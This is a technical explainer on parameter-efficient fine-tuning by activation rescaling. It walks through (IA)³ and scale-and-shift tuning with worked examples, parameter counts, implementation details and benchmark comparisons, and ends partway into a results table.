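# Learned activation rescaling: (IA)³, scale-and-shift tuning and what they show about fine-tuning

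## What is activation rescaling, and where did it come from?

Activation rescaling adapts a trained neural network to a new task without changing any of its weights, the numbers that are learned in training and stay the same for every input. Each layer of the network uses its weights to compute activations, which are numbers that depend on the input. Rescaling adds a few learned vectors that multiply these activations entry by entry.

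Suppose a layer produces the activation (2, 1, 4) and the learned vector is (1, 0, 1.5). Multiplying them entry by entry gives (2, 0, 6). The first entry is unchanged, the second becomes zero, and the third grows by half. If the next input produces (−3, 5, 2), the same multipliers give (−3, 0, 3). A negative multiplier would flip an entry's sign. No entry affects any other, so the operation takes very little compute but is also very restricted. A rescaling vector starts as all ones, so it doesn't change the model's behavior before training.

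The best-known version for language models is (IA)³, which rescales three sets of activations inside a transformer. Liu, Tam and colleagues introduced it in *Few-Shot Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning is Better and Cheaper than In-Context Learning* (2022).

### Inside a transformer layer

A transformer receives text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps one vector for each. This vector is called the residual stream. Each layer computes something from it and adds the result back to it, so the final vector is the token's starting vector plus what each layer added.

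Each layer has an attention part and a feed-forward part. Attention moves information between tokens. Three weight matrices turn each token's vector into a query, a key and a value (Lialin, Deshpande and colleagues, 2023, *Scaling Down to Scale Up*). The dot product of one token's query with another token's key gives a score. A softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one, and the token receives the weighted average of the values. The keys therefore help determine which tokens the information comes from, and the values contain that information.

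The feed-forward part processes each token separately. One matrix expands the token's vector into a longer hidden vector, often four times as long. A nonlinear function then acts on each hidden entry, and a second matrix maps the result back to the width of the residual stream. The nonlinear function is commonly ReLU, which sets negative entries to zero.

A channel is one coordinate of any of these activation vectors, such as the 57th entry of a key. A channel of the feed-forward hidden vector is also called a neuron. Its weights in the first matrix give the direction it reads from, and its weights in the second give the direction it writes to. Multiplying a neuron's activation by 1.5 makes its contribution to the residual stream 1.5 times as large without changing the direction.

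### Channels and features

A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as "this text is in French" or "this text mentions a dog". *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) treats features as directions in activation space. An activation vector is then a sum of feature directions, each multiplied by how strongly its feature is present. A feature's direction may lie along a single channel, but it doesn't have to.

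How likely that is depends on the place in the network. Rotating all the vectors in the residual stream, and the neighbouring weights to compensate, would change the coordinates but leave the model's outputs the same, so there is no reason to expect a single residual-stream channel to mean anything in particular. In the feed-forward hidden layer, the nonlinear function acts on each coordinate separately, so features are somewhat more likely to line up with neurons. Even there, Elhage and colleagues report that neurons with one clear meaning seem rare in large language models.

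One explanation is superposition, the storage of more features than there are channels. The feature directions then have to overlap, and one channel contributes to several features. In their toy networks, Elhage and colleagues found that five features formed the corners of a pentagon in a two-dimensional space once each feature was absent from most inputs. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, use a stricter definition that also requires a single decoder to recover each feature's value to a stated accuracy. They also point out that a neuron can mix features without superposition because the feature directions aren't aligned with the channels.

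That second case matters for rescaling, as an example with two channels shows. "French" lies along the direction (1, 1) and "dog" along (1, −1). These directions are perpendicular, so two channels have room for both features. A French text without a dog gives the activation (1, 1). Setting the second channel's multiplier to zero changes this to (1, 0), which is half of (1, 1) plus half of (1, −1), so turning down one channel has weakened "French" and switched on "dog". Later layers receive the same input as they would from a text that is somewhat French and somewhat about dogs. A rescaling vector therefore turns individual channels up or down, but one has to check whether it does the same for individual features.

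### Fine-tuning and its cheaper substitutes

Full fine-tuning continues the training of a pretrained model on new data and updates every weight. It is the standard for judging other methods, but it produces a complete copy of the model for each task. For GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, each copy takes up 350 gigabytes. Training needs far more memory than storing the model does (12 to 20 times the size of the weights, Lialin and colleagues estimate), because the optimizer keeps several extra numbers for every weight it trains.

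Parameter-efficient fine-tuning (PEFT) reduces this resource use by freezing most or all of the model's weights. The model still computes with the frozen weights, but the optimizer updates only a small set of parameters, usually new ones.

The most widely used PEFT method is LoRA (low-rank adaptation), introduced by Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021). It freezes a weight matrix W₀ and adds the product BA of two thin trained matrices. B starts at zero, so the model is unchanged at first. B is d × r and A is r × k, so the change has rank at most r, and r can be as small as one or two. After training, one can compute W₀ + BA once and store the sum, so the adapted model runs as fast as the original.

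For a square matrix of width 4,096, full fine-tuning trains about 16.8 million numbers, LoRA at rank 4 trains 32,768, and rescaling the matrix's output trains 4,096. After training, the rescaling vector can be multiplied into the matrix, a step known as merging, so that, like LoRA, it adds no overhead at inference. Rescaling is unusual among the popular PEFT methods. *PEFT-Ref* (Sabry and Belz, 2023) sorted seven of them by how the new parameters enter the model, and only (IA)³ worked by multiplying, while the other six added or concatenated something.

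### One multiplier per hidden unit

The idea is older than the transformer and was used in speech recognition, where systems must cope with voices that differ from their training data, usually with little recorded speech from each new speaker. In *Learning Hidden Unit Contributions for Unsupervised Acoustic Model Adaptation*, Swietojanski, Li and Renals (2016) gave each hidden unit of an acoustic network one learned multiplier per speaker and froze everything else. They credit Trentin, who worked on learning rates, with learning such multipliers, and Abdel-Hamid and Jiang with using them to adapt to speakers.

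Their networks typically had six hidden layers of 2,048 units, or 12,288 multipliers per speaker. They trained the multipliers without human transcripts, using the unadapted network's first transcription of the new speaker's recordings as the target. On one test set of TED talks, the share of wrongly recognized words fell from 22.1% to 19.1%, and on another set, ten seconds of speech was enough for a measurable gain. On telephone conversations, the error fell only from 21.7% to 20.7%, while an established technique that transforms the input features reached 20.2%.

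Swietojanski and colleagues describe a network as a weighted sum of basis functions, one for each hidden unit, an idea that returns in later work. Training on many speakers produces the functions, and adaptation changes only the proportions in which they mix. The researchers also built a case where this fails. They trained a network with four hidden units on points from two different curves at once. The resulting units suited the average of the two curves, and no reweighting of them fit the target curve well. To address this, they trained the units together with speaker-specific multipliers from the start, which lowered the TED error further, to 18.0%. How far rescaling can go evidently depends on the earlier training.

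### From a fixed scale to a computed one

Researchers in image generation arrived at the same technique by a different route. In a convolutional image network, a channel is a map of one detector's output at every position in the image, and one multiplier scales the whole map. Many of these networks already had the parts needed for rescaling in their normalization layers, which bring each channel to mean zero and standard deviation one, then apply a learned multiplier (the scale) and a learned offset (the shift).

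Dumoulin, Shlens and Kudlur (2016), in *A Learned Representation For Artistic Style*, trained a network to redraw photographs in the style of 32 artworks. All styles shared the convolutional weights, but each had its own scales and shifts, about 3,000 parameters in a network of 1.6 million. To add a Monet later, they froze the shared weights and trained only new scales and shifts. After 5,000 steps, the pictures were comparable to those of a dedicated network trained from scratch for 40,000. They suggested that the shared weights might encode "elements of style" which the scales inhibit or enhance, but said they had not tested this. Their suggestion is an early statement of the hypothesis that later sections examine.

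Both of these systems use static rescaling, so once the speaker or style is chosen, the same vector applies to every input. In input-dependent rescaling, the network computes the multipliers from an input each time it runs. This lets it treat two inputs differently, but the multipliers can't be merged into the weights as a static vector can, because they have no single value.

Within months, style transfer methods began to derive scales and shifts from the style image. Huang and Belongie (2017), in *Arbitrary Style Transfer in Real-time with Adaptive Instance Normalization*, dropped the learned scales. Their method, AdaIN, normalizes each channel of the content image, multiplies it by the standard deviation of the same channel in the style image, and adds the style channel's mean. Any painting can supply the style, even one that was not in the training data. Ghiasi, Lee and colleagues (2017),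 in *Exploring the structure of a real-time, arbitrary neural artistic stylization network*, instead trained a second network to predict the scales and shifts from the style image.

The cleanest comparison of static with input-dependent rescaling from this period is in *Modulating early visual processing by language* (de Vries, Strub and colleagues, 2017), which tested systems on questions about photographs. Its method, conditional batch normalization, freezes a pretrained image network and trains a small network to turn each question into changes to the scales and shifts of the image network's normalization layers. The system answered 58.05% of questions correctly with the image network unchanged, 58.98% with static tuning of the scales and shifts, and 60.82% when they were computed from the question. Ordinary fine-tuning of the image network's last stage lowered accuracy to 56.91%, though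 that result shouldn't be given much weight. In a guessing game about a hidden object, fine-tuning the last stage slightly beat static tuning, with 27.48% errors against 27.94%. Question-dependent rescaling again did best, with 25.06% errors.

*FiLM* (Perez, Strub and colleagues, 2017), short for feature-wise linear modulation, separated the idea from normalization. It computed a scale γ and a shift β for every channel from the text of a question and applied γx + β inside an image network. On CLEVR, a set of multi-step questions about computer-drawn objects, the system reached 97.7% accuracy, compared with 92.6% for people. The trained model depended mostly on the scales. Replacing them with their average over the training set lowered accuracy by 65.4 percentage points, while doing the same to the shifts lowered it by 1.0. Many scales were near zero, which shuts a channel off, and 36% were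 negative.

The literature uses the word "gating" in two senses. *Feature-wise transformations* (2018), a review of the whole family, uses it for selecting features by multiplying them by a number between 0 and 1. When FiLM's designers restricted its scales to that range, it lost accuracy and did no better than a version with no scaling. This report uses "gating" more broadly, for any change in how strongly something the network already computes affects later layers, including switching it off or reversing its sign, as those negative values do.

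FiLM's main result provides little evidence about pretrained networks, because its modulated layers trained together with the scales and could adapt to them. In a follow-up experiment closer to that case, Perez and colleagues froze the visual side of the trained model and trained only the language side on 18,000 questions that people had written freely. Accuracy on such questions rose from 56.6% to 75.9%. All of that gain had to reach the image network through scales and shifts, although some of it surely came from a better grasp of unfamiliar words.

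When Liu and colleagues brought rescaling to large language models in 2022, they went back to static vectors, with one set per task. They did this because vectors that act on activations let a single batch mix examples from different tasks, each with its own multipliers, without changing the underlying model. Scale-and-shift tuning (SSF), published the same year for vision models, pairs each multiplier with a learned offset.

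If a few multipliers per layer can turn a general model into a good classifier or an assistant that follows instructions, pretraining may have already built the necessary features, and adaptation may mostly adjust their strength. The success of rescaling doesn't settle this, because channels are not features, as the French text with its phantom dog showed. A multiplier in one layer also changes the inputs of every layer after it, so many simple rescalings together might compute something the original model never did.

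## What exactly do the three vectors of (IA)³ change?

(IA)³ stands for "Infused Adapter by Inhibiting and Amplifying Inner Activations", and the ³ refers to the three words beginning with I and the three beginning with A. The method gives each layer three rescaling vectors: l_k for the keys, l_v for the values and l_ff for the feed-forward hidden activations. In preliminary experiments, Liu and colleagues found that they didn't need to rescale anything else.

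With the vectors in place, the attention part of a layer computes

softmax( Q (l_k ⊙ Kᵀ) / √d_k ) (l_v ⊙ V)

and the feed-forward part computes

( l_ff ⊙ γ(W₁x) ) W₂

Q, K and V contain the queries, keys and values of all the tokens. The symbol ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry, with the same vector for every token. The number d_k is the width of a key, γ is the nonlinear function, and W₁ and W₂ are the feed-forward matrices. If every entry of the three vectors is one, these are the formulas of an ordinary transformer.

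A layer usually runs several attention operations, called heads, in parallel. Each head has its own slice of the query, key and value channels, and its own multipliers. The examples below use a single head.

### Keys: which tokens to read from

With the rescaling vector in place, the score that a query q gives to a token with the key k is

score = (l₁q₁k₁ + l₂q₂k₂ + …) / √d_k

Each channel contributes one product to the score, and its multiplier sets how much that product counts.

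Suppose keys have two channels and the query is (2, 1). Token A has the key (2, 0) and token B has the key (0, 3). Before rescaling, the dot products of the query with the keys are 4 for A and 3 for B. After division by √2 and the softmax, A receives 67% of the attention and B 33%. If l_k is (0.5, 1.5), the dot products become 2 for A and 4.5 for B, and A receives 15% of the attention and B 85%. The querying token now takes most of its information from B, although the frozen weights, the query and the original keys have not changed.

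If all the multipliers in a head equal the same number c, every score is multiplied by c. With c above one, attention concentrates further on the tokens that already scored highest, and with c between zero and one it spreads out. A negative c reverses the ranking. With c at zero, all the scores are equal and the head averages over every token it can see, so zeroing the keys doesn't switch a head off. (T5, the model family that Liu and colleagues worked with, also adds a learned term for relative position to the scores in self-attention. The key vector doesn't affect that term.)

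A key channel's multiplier has no effect if the channel has the same value for every token, because it then adds the same amount to every score, which leaves the softmax output unchanged. A separate vector for the queries would also be redundant in this formula. It would multiply the same terms q₁k₁, q₂k₂ and so on, so only the product of the two multipliers would matter.

### Values: what gets copied

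If token t receives the attention weight a_t and has the value v_t, the head's result is

Σ a_t (l_v ⊙ v_t) = l_v ⊙ Σ a_t v_t

The vector l_v doesn't appear in the attention weights. It changes what the head copies and leaves the same layer's attention pattern alone.

To continue the example with the original weights of 67% and 33%, let A's value be (4, 1) and B's be (1, 4). The head's result is about (3, 2). If l_v is (0, 1.5), the result becomes (0, 3). The head still reads mostly from A, but it now passes on nothing from the first channel and 50% more from the second.

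An output matrix then maps this result into the residual stream, so each value channel writes in a fixed direction. Setting all of a head's value multipliers to zero switches the head off, apart from any constant offset in the output matrix's layer. But l_v applies the same multipliers to every token, so it can't remove a channel for some tokens and keep it for others.

A value multiplier can still change attention in later layers, because it alters the residual stream from which those layers compute their queries and keys. For example, a value multiplier in layer 3 may well change which tokens layer 10 attends to.

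### Feed-forward activations: how much each neuron writes

The feed-forward vector has the simplest effect. Call the activation of neuron j a_j and its write direction w_j. The output of the feed-forward part is then

l₁a₁w₁ + l₂a₂w₂ + l₃a₃w₃ + …

Suppose three neurons have the write directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), and a token activates them at 3, 0 and 2. The original output is 3 × (1, 0) + 2 × (1, 1) = (5, 2). With the multipliers (1, 5, −1), the third neuron's contribution changes sign and the output is (1, −2). The multiplier of 5 has no effect on this token because the second neuron's activation is 0, which no multiplier can change.

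A multiplier of zero removes the neuron from the computation for every input. If the neuron's write direction raises the probability of formal words, a multiplier of 2 doubles the neuron's output along that direction whenever it is active, but the effect on the final probabilities may not double.

A negative multiplier makes a neuron push the residual stream in the opposite direction, though the neuron still responds to exactly the same inputs. With ReLU, activations are never negative, so the pretrained neuron could write only in the direction of w_j. A sign change therefore produces a response that this neuron didn't have in the original model, even though it still writes along the same line in activation space. Whether this counts as adjusting an old feature or making a new one is partly a matter of definition, and this report counts it as gating.

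The three vectors don't change what a neuron detects as long as its layer receives the same input as before, but layers after the first rescaled one receive different input.

### How training sets the multipliers

Starting the vectors at zero instead of one would zero out the keys, the values and the feed-forward output in every layer. For the same reason, ordinary weight decay is an awkward choice here. It pulls the vectors toward zero, which shrinks these activations, rather than toward one, which leaves the pretrained model unchanged.

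The gradient for a neuron's multiplier has a simple form. Let g_t be the gradient of the loss with respect to the feed-forward output at token t, that is, the direction in which changing the output would increase the loss fastest. Then

∂Loss/∂l_j = Σ a_{t,j} (g_t · w_j)

where the sum runs over all the tokens in the batch. The dot product measures whether writing along w_j at that token would raise or lower the loss, and the activation measures how much the neuron is writing there. If the total is negative, gradient descent raises the multiplier.

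Suppose the neuron is active at two tokens, with activations 3 and 1, and the dot products are −0.2 and 0.5. The gradient is −0.6 + 0.5 = −0.1, so the multiplier rises slightly. A larger multiplier would help at the first token and hurt at the second, but it has to be the same for both. A neuron that is inactive on all the training text gets a gradient of zero, so its multiplier stays at one. A multiplier that has reached zero can recover, because l_j isn't a factor in the gradient formula.

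Unlike (IA)³, full fine-tuning can turn the neuron's write direction w_j, whose gradient is the vector Σ a_{t,j} g_t. At the start of training, the multiplier's gradient is the dot product of this vector with w_j. It therefore keeps the part of the full update that would lengthen or shorten w_j and discards the part that would turn it.

Gradients still have to pass back through the frozen network to reach the multipliers in early layers. Lialin and colleagues therefore list (IA)³ among the methods that save memory and disk space but don't reduce the computation needed for backpropagation.

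### Several tasks in one batch, or one merged model

A company that has used (IA)³ to adapt one model to many tasks can keep the vectors separate from the weights and look up the right ones for each example. If a batch contains a customer complaint to classify and a legal clause to check, the frozen matrices process both together. Between the matrix multiplications, the program multiplies the first example's activations by the complaint vectors and the second's by the legal vectors. LoRA can also keep its trained matrices separate, but then each task in the batch needs its own small matrix products. Liu and colleagues call this kind of method "costly or onerous" for mixed batches.

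The company can also merge the vectors into the weights if a copy of the model will serve only one task. Keys and values come directly out of a matrix multiplication, and

l ⊙ (Wx) = (l ⊙ W)x

where l ⊙ W means multiplying each row of W by its multiplier. If the layer also adds a constant offset to its output (a bias), that has to be multiplied too.

Lialin and colleagues write that l_v and l_k can be merged in this way but that l_ff remains as an overhead, and their comparison of methods lists "gating" as the inference cost of (IA)³. This is a mistake, though an understandable one. The feed-forward vector acts after the nonlinear function, so in general one can't move it back into W₁. But it can move forward into W₂. With the matrix written on the left, as in the equation above,

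W₂(l_ff ⊙ h) = (W₂ diag(l_ff))h

where h is the hidden activation and diag(l_ff) is a matrix with the multipliers on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. This multiplies each column of W₂ by one number, and the columns of W₂ are the neurons' write directions. In the three-neuron example, the columns (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1) become (1, 0), (0, 5) and (−1, −1). Applying the new matrix to the original activations (3, 0, 2) gives (1, −2), the same result as before. The pseudocode that Lialin and colleagues print for the method even has the multiplication by W₂ on the line directly after the rescaling.

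Existing software relies on this. Hugging Face's *IA3*, the documentation for a widely used open-source implementation, states that the method adds no inference latency because users can merge the vectors. The source code in MindNLP's *IA3*, a version of that implementation for another machine learning framework, merges every layer that carries a rescaling vector, including the feed-forward ones. The code raises an error for models loaded in 8-bit or 4-bit form, which rounds the weights heavily.

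After merging, a batch can no longer mix tasks. A multiplier of zero also sets the weights it scales to zero, so dividing by the multipliers cannot recover the original model, and one has to keep a copy of it.

### Counting the parameters

Liu and colleagues used T0, a version of Google's T5 that its developers had further trained on many tasks written as prompts. It has an encoder, which reads the input, and a decoder, which writes the output. Each decoder layer has two attention parts, one for the text written so far and one for the encoder's tokens, and so needs two key vectors and two value vectors. With L layers in each half, the method adds

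L(d_k + d_v + d_ff) parameters in the encoder

L(2d_k + 2d_v + d_ff) parameters in the decoder

Here d_k and d_v must be the combined widths of all the heads, whereas the d_k under the square root in the attention formula is the width of one head.

The smaller T0 model, T0-3B, has the configuration of T5 1.1 XL: 24 layers in each half, 32 heads of 64 channels each (2,048 channels in total), and 5,120 neurons per layer. The count is

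encoder: 24 × (2,048 + 2,048 + 5,120) = 221,184

decoder: 24 × (4,096 + 4,096 + 5,120) = 319,488

total: 540,672

This agrees with the 540,000 that Liu and colleagues report. It also confirms that the heads don't share multipliers, since sharing them would reduce the total to about 255,000. Hugging Face lists an 11.4-gigabyte file for the underlying model, *t5-v1_1-xl*, which is about 2.85 billion weights at four bytes each. The multipliers amount to 0.019% of that, or 0.018% of a nominal three billion. LoRA at rank 4 trained 9.1 million parameters on the same model, 17 times as many.

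The label "3B" can mislead anyone who repeats the calculation. According to T5X, Google's code library for these models, the 1.1 series replaced the original "3B" model with "XL" and changed its shape. The original T5-3B has 16,384 neurons per layer and 4,096 key channels, so (IA)³ would add about 1.38 million parameters to it, two and a half times as many as it adds to XL. The two models are similar in size, but the number of multipliers depends on the widths of the activations and not directly on the number of weights.

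For the 11-billion-parameter T0, the vectors for one task take up 4.2 megabytes. Liu and colleagues point out that the vectors for 10,000 tasks would need about as much disk space as the model itself (41.5 gigabytes).

### What is different in current models

Most current language models have only a decoder, and their layers differ from the 2022 formulas in ways that affect all three vectors. For Meta's Llama family and the many open models that have copied its design, Hugging Face recommends attaching the vectors to the matrices k_proj, v_proj and down_proj. The vectors multiply the outputs of k_proj and v_proj, which are the keys and values, and the input of down_proj, the second feed-forward matrix.

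**Gated feed-forward layers.** Llama computes its hidden activation from two matrices instead of one:

h = SiLU(W_gate x) ⊙ (W_up x)

SiLU is a smooth relative of ReLU. The pretrained gated layer already multiplies each channel by a number that depends on the input, and (IA)³ adds a constant multiplier. The sum over neurons keeps its form, with h_j as the activation of neuron j. Unlike a ReLU activation, h_j can be strongly negative as well as positive, so a gated neuron can already contribute in either direction along the line set by its output weights. A negative (IA)³ multiplier reverses the direction of that contribution for each input.

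Because the two branches are multiplied together, rescaling h has the same effect as rescaling the output of W_up. One can therefore merge l_ff into the rows of W_up or the columns of W_down. Rescaling the output of W_gate before the SiLU would instead change how sharply the neuron turns on. T0, the model in the experiments, also has gated layers (see the T5X notes on the 1.1 series), so the published formula with a single W₁ was already a simplification.

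In many models, several query heads share one key head and one value head, which saves memory when generating text. Llama 3 8B has 32 query heads but only eight key heads and eight value heads, so each key multiplier changes the scores of four query heads, and each value multiplier changes what those four heads copy.

Sharing heads also puts a larger share of the multipliers in the feed-forward layers. Llama 2 7B, which doesn't share heads, has 32 layers with 4,096 key channels, 4,096 value channels and 11,008 neurons each, or 614,400 multipliers in total. Llama 3 8B is slightly larger but needs only 524,288, because its keys and values have 1,024 channels each. Feed-forward neurons account for 87.5% of these, compared with 57% in Llama 2 7B and 45% in T0-3B. Results for (IA)³ on a recent model such as Llama 3 8B therefore come from a version with a much larger share of its multipliers on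 neurons, and a smaller share on attention, than the one Liu and colleagues tested.

**Rotary position encoding.** Llama represents the order of tokens by grouping the channels of each query and key into pairs and rotating every pair by an angle that grows with the token's position. The score then depends on the distance between two tokens. The output of k_proj is the key before this rotation, so the multipliers act first. For one pair of channels, with φ as the difference between the two tokens' angles, the contribution to the score (before division by √d_k) is

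l₁k₁(q₁ cos φ + q₂ sin φ) + l₂k₂(q₂ cos φ − q₁ sin φ)

When φ is zero, this reduces to l₁q₁k₁ + l₂q₂k₂. When φ is a quarter turn, it becomes l₁k₁q₂ − l₂k₂q₁, so the first key channel multiplies the second query channel. Each multiplier still scales one key channel, but its effect on the score varies with distance.

The order of the two steps matters for merging. If the multipliers acted after the rotation, each would scale a mixture of two key channels, and that mixture would change with position. Unless the two multipliers in a pair were equal, no fixed change to the key matrix could reproduce their effect, and scores would depend on the tokens' absolute positions as well as the distance between them. Some newer models, such as Qwen3, normalize each head's keys between k_proj and the rotation. Multiplying all of a head's key channels by the same positive number has practically no effect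 there, so the key vector cannot sharpen or flatten attention this way.

### The same name for different operations

Software doesn't always apply the three vectors where the original formulas put them. An older version of Hugging Face's default settings follows the formulas for Llama and Mistral, scaling keys, values and feed-forward activations, but scales queries instead of keys for Qwen2, Gemma and Phi. This substitution matters because of rotary encoding and shared key heads; without them, the multipliers would apply to the same query-key products. Each query head gets its own multipliers, and Qwen2 7B has 3,584 query channels per layer but only 512 key channels.

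For OPT, an older model family from Meta, the defaults rescale queries and keys but not values, so the vector that changes what attention copies is missing. GPT-2 computes queries, keys and values with one combined matrix, and the defaults rescale all of that matrix's output. AI2 Tango, a library from the Allen Institute for AI, separates the parts of such a matrix and does not rescale the queries.

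The AI2 code also departs from the formula in GPT-2, OPT and several other models without gated layers, where it rescales the output of the first feed-forward matrix before the nonlinear function. With ReLU, this changes the result only if the multiplier is negative. For example, if a neuron receives −2 from the first matrix, ReLU sets it to zero, and a multiplier of −1 applied afterwards leaves it at zero. Applied before the ReLU, the same multiplier turns −2 into 2 and the neuron fires. The neuron then responds to inputs it used to ignore and ignores those it used to respond to, so the multiplier does more than scale its output. AI2 adapted its code from the original implementation. In T0's gated layers, rescaling the output of a first-stage matrix can still match the published formula, so the difference probably arose when the code was adapted to models without a gate.

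A one-character error in the settings can drop one of the vectors. The T5 example in Hugging Face's documentation lists the feed-forward matrix as "w0", with a zero, but the default settings use "wo", with the letter o. Someone who copies the example would train the key and value vectors but leave the feed-forward neurons unscaled.

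## What does adding a shift to the scale change?

However large its multipliers, (IA)³ can't make a silent channel speak up. Scale-and-shift tuning (SSF) gets around this with a second learned vector that is simply added. Lian, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *Scaling & Shifting Your Features*, proposed it for image models. Wherever SSF acts on an activation x, it computes

y = γ ⊙ x + β

where γ is the rescaling vector and β is the shift. The entries of γ start close to one and those of β close to zero, so training begins from roughly the pretrained model. When Lian and colleagues started both around zero, accuracy on CIFAR-100 (small photographs in 100 classes) fell from 93.99% to 90.11%, and some runs did not converge at all.

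The reasoning behind scale-and-shift tuning is that a new task's images have different statistics from the pretraining images. A scale and a shift can correct each channel's mean and spread, much as they do in a normalization layer.

### Where the pairs go, and how they disappear again

Lian and colleagues worked mainly with ViT-B/16, a vision transformer. It cuts an image into patches of 16 by 16 pixels, turns each patch into a vector and processes the vectors as tokens, in layers much like those of a language model. SSF puts a pair (γ, β) after every operation that has its own weights. These operations are the patch embedding, the normalizations, and the matrix multiplications in the attention and feed-forward parts.

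Scale-and-shift tuning learns a scale and a shift for each channel. ViT-B/16 has 12 layers and token vectors of 768 entries. Each layer has 8,448 channels: two normalizations (768 each), queries, keys and values (2,304 together), an attention output (768), a feed-forward hidden vector (3,072) and a feed-forward output (768). The 12 layers, the patch embedding and a final normalization have 102,912 channels in total, which gives 205,824 parameters. *Lessons and Insights from a Unifying Study of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (Mai, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) lists a matching 0.205 million.

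In the feed-forward part, SSF, unlike (IA)³, acts directly on the output of the first matrix, before the nonlinear function, and again on the output of the second.

The vectors are the same for every image. FiLM and AdaIN compute theirs from an input, but Lian and colleagues wanted γ and β to describe the whole dataset of the new task. Computing them would also take an extra network and rule out merging. With static vectors, merging works as it does for the keys and values in (IA)³, except that the shift joins the layer's offset. If the preceding layer computes Wt + b from its input t, then

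γ ⊙ (Wt + b) + β = (γ ⊙ W)t + (γ ⊙ b + β)

For example, a channel with weights (2, −1) and offset 1 turns the input (3, 1) into 6 − 1 + 1 = 6. A scale of 0.5 and a shift of 2 then change this to 0.5 × 6 + 2 = 5. Merging the scale and shift into the channel gives weights (1, −0.5) and offset 2.5, which produce the same output, 3 − 0.5 + 2.5 = 5.

### What a shift can do that a scale can't

A shift can move the threshold at which a neuron starts to fire. Suppose a ReLU neuron receives x − 2 from the first matrix, where x is some quantity in the input. It fires when x is above 2. A positive multiplier makes it fire more strongly or more weakly, but still only above 2. A shift of 1 before the ReLU gives x − 1, so the neuron now fires for any x above 1, including inputs that used to leave it silent. (ViT-B/16 uses GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU, so its thresholds are gradual.)

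A shift after the nonlinear function has a simpler effect. It adds the same vector to the output for every token, since W₂(h + β) = W₂h + W₂β. In the earlier example with three neurons, the activations were (3, 0, 2), and a multiplier of 5 left the second neuron at 0. A shift of 1 would raise its activation to 1 and add its write direction, (0, 1), to the output. Shifting several neurons still adds only one constant vector to the residual stream.

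That constant vector can point in any direction, which helps when features don't line up with channels. In the earlier two-channel example, "French" lies along (1, 1) and "dog" along (1, −1), so no pair of multipliers can strengthen "French" and leave "dog" unchanged on every input. Adding (0.5, 0.5) can, but it adds the same half unit of "French" even to English text, whereas a multiplier changes each channel in proportion to its activation.

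A shift β on the keys has no effect on attention, because it adds the same amount, q · β, to every score of a query q, and the softmax cancels it. In ViT-B/16, this applies to 9,216 of SSF's shifts. A shift on the queries adds β · k to the score of a token with the key k, so the head gives more weight to tokens with certain keys, whatever the query. A shift on the values adds β to the head's output, because the attention weights sum to one.

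### The original results

Lian and colleagues started from a ViT-B/16 pretrained on ImageNet-21K, a collection of about 14 million images. On five fine-grained datasets, where the task is to tell apart species of birds or models of cars, for example, SSF averaged 90.72% and full fine-tuning 88.54%. On VTAB-1k, a set of 19 varied tasks with 1,000 training images each, SSF reached 73.10% and full fine-tuning 65.57%. These are leads of 2.18 and 7.53 percentage points. (The "2.46%" and "11.48%" in the paper are the same gains as a proportion of full fine-tuning's accuracy.)

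On ImageNet-1K, which has 1.28 million training images, the order reversed, and full fine-tuning scored 83.58% to SSF's 83.10%. Lian and colleagues suggest that full fine-tuning overfits when images are scarce, and that ImageNet-1K has enough of them to prevent this. The order also depended on the network. On CIFAR-100, SSF was ahead by 0.17 points with ViT-B/16, but behind by 0.69 points with ConvNeXt-B, a convolutional network, and by 1.68 with AS-MLP-B, which uses neither attention nor ordinary convolutions.

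SSF did much worse on tasks that require more than a label for the whole image. In object detection, it reached an average precision of 34.9, compared with 43.7 for full fine-tuning and 31.7 with the pretrained backbone left unchanged. In semantic segmentation, which assigns a class to every pixel, SSF scored 38.9, compared with 44.5 for full fine-tuning and 35.7 with the unchanged backbone. SSF achieved a little over a quarter of full fine-tuning's gain over the unchanged backbone in detection, and somewhat more than a third in segmentation. These experiments used a smaller network with less pretraining (on ImageNet-1K), which may explain part of the gap.

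Lian and colleagues tested how much each part of SSF contributes by removing one component at a time on CIFAR-100. Accuracy was 93.99% with full SSF, 93.74% without the shifts and 93.49% without the scales. Tuning only the scales and shifts of the normalization layers gave 93.26%, and training only a new classifier on top of the frozen network gave 88.70%.

*Scaling & Shifting Your Features* concludes that the scale might matter more than the shift, but the evidence is thin. On a test set of 10,000 images, removing the shifts lost 25 correct answers and removing the scales lost 50, and the paper gives no error bars. Its results for BitFit give a rough idea of how much such numbers vary. BitFit is an older method that trains only the offsets a model already has. In ViT-B/16, every operation that SSF adjusts already has an offset b, and adding a shift β just gives a new offset, b + β. BitFit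 and SSF without scales can therefore produce exactly the same models. Their accuracies still differed by 0.10 points (93.39% for BitFit and 93.49% for SSF without scales), presumably because of details of training.

The number of adapted layers made a larger difference. Using SSF in only the first two layers reached 92.69%, which achieved three quarters of the improvement that SSF in all twelve layers made over the frozen network. Adapting the remaining ten layers added 1.30 points.

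After tuning models on ImageNet-1K, Lian and colleagues also tested them on unusual images. On ImageNet-A, photographs chosen because another network had misclassified them, SSF scored 45.88% and full fine-tuning 34.49%. On ImageNet-R, which consists of drawings, sculptures and other renditions, the scores were 56.77% and 51.29%. SSF also had a lower error on images corrupted by blur, noise and other distortions (41.47 against 46.47). The researchers think SSF did better because freezing most of the weights preserves what the model learned in pretraining.

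That can't be the full explanation. Training only the classifier freezes the entire backbone, and it did no better than full fine-tuning on ImageNet-A (33.91%) or on the corrupted images (an error of 46.91). BitFit came close to SSF on all three tests, with 42.12%, 55.94% and an error of 41.90, so most of the benefit doesn't depend on the scales.

### Does the lead survive equal tuning?

Steitz and Roth (2024) challenged the VTAB-1k result in *Adapters Strike Back*. They found that the released SSF code picked the training epoch with the best accuracy on the test images, which lets the test set influence the choice of model. They reran SSF for the full 100 epochs and retrained the full fine-tuning baseline with a more suitable learning rate. The SSF paper had taken its baseline from an earlier publication on a different method.

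Mai and colleagues compared 14 PEFT methods and tuned the learning rate, weight decay and other settings of each in the same way. The table below compares both re-evaluations with the original results. Like most later papers, it averages over the three groups of VTAB tasks instead of the 19 individual tasks. *DTL* (2023), a paper on another PEFT method, gives the original results averaged this way as 75.7% for SSF and 68.9% for full fine-tuning.

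| VTAB-1k accuracy (%) | Original figures, from *DTL* | Steitz and Roth | Mai and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier only | 57.6 | 61.0 | 61.9 |
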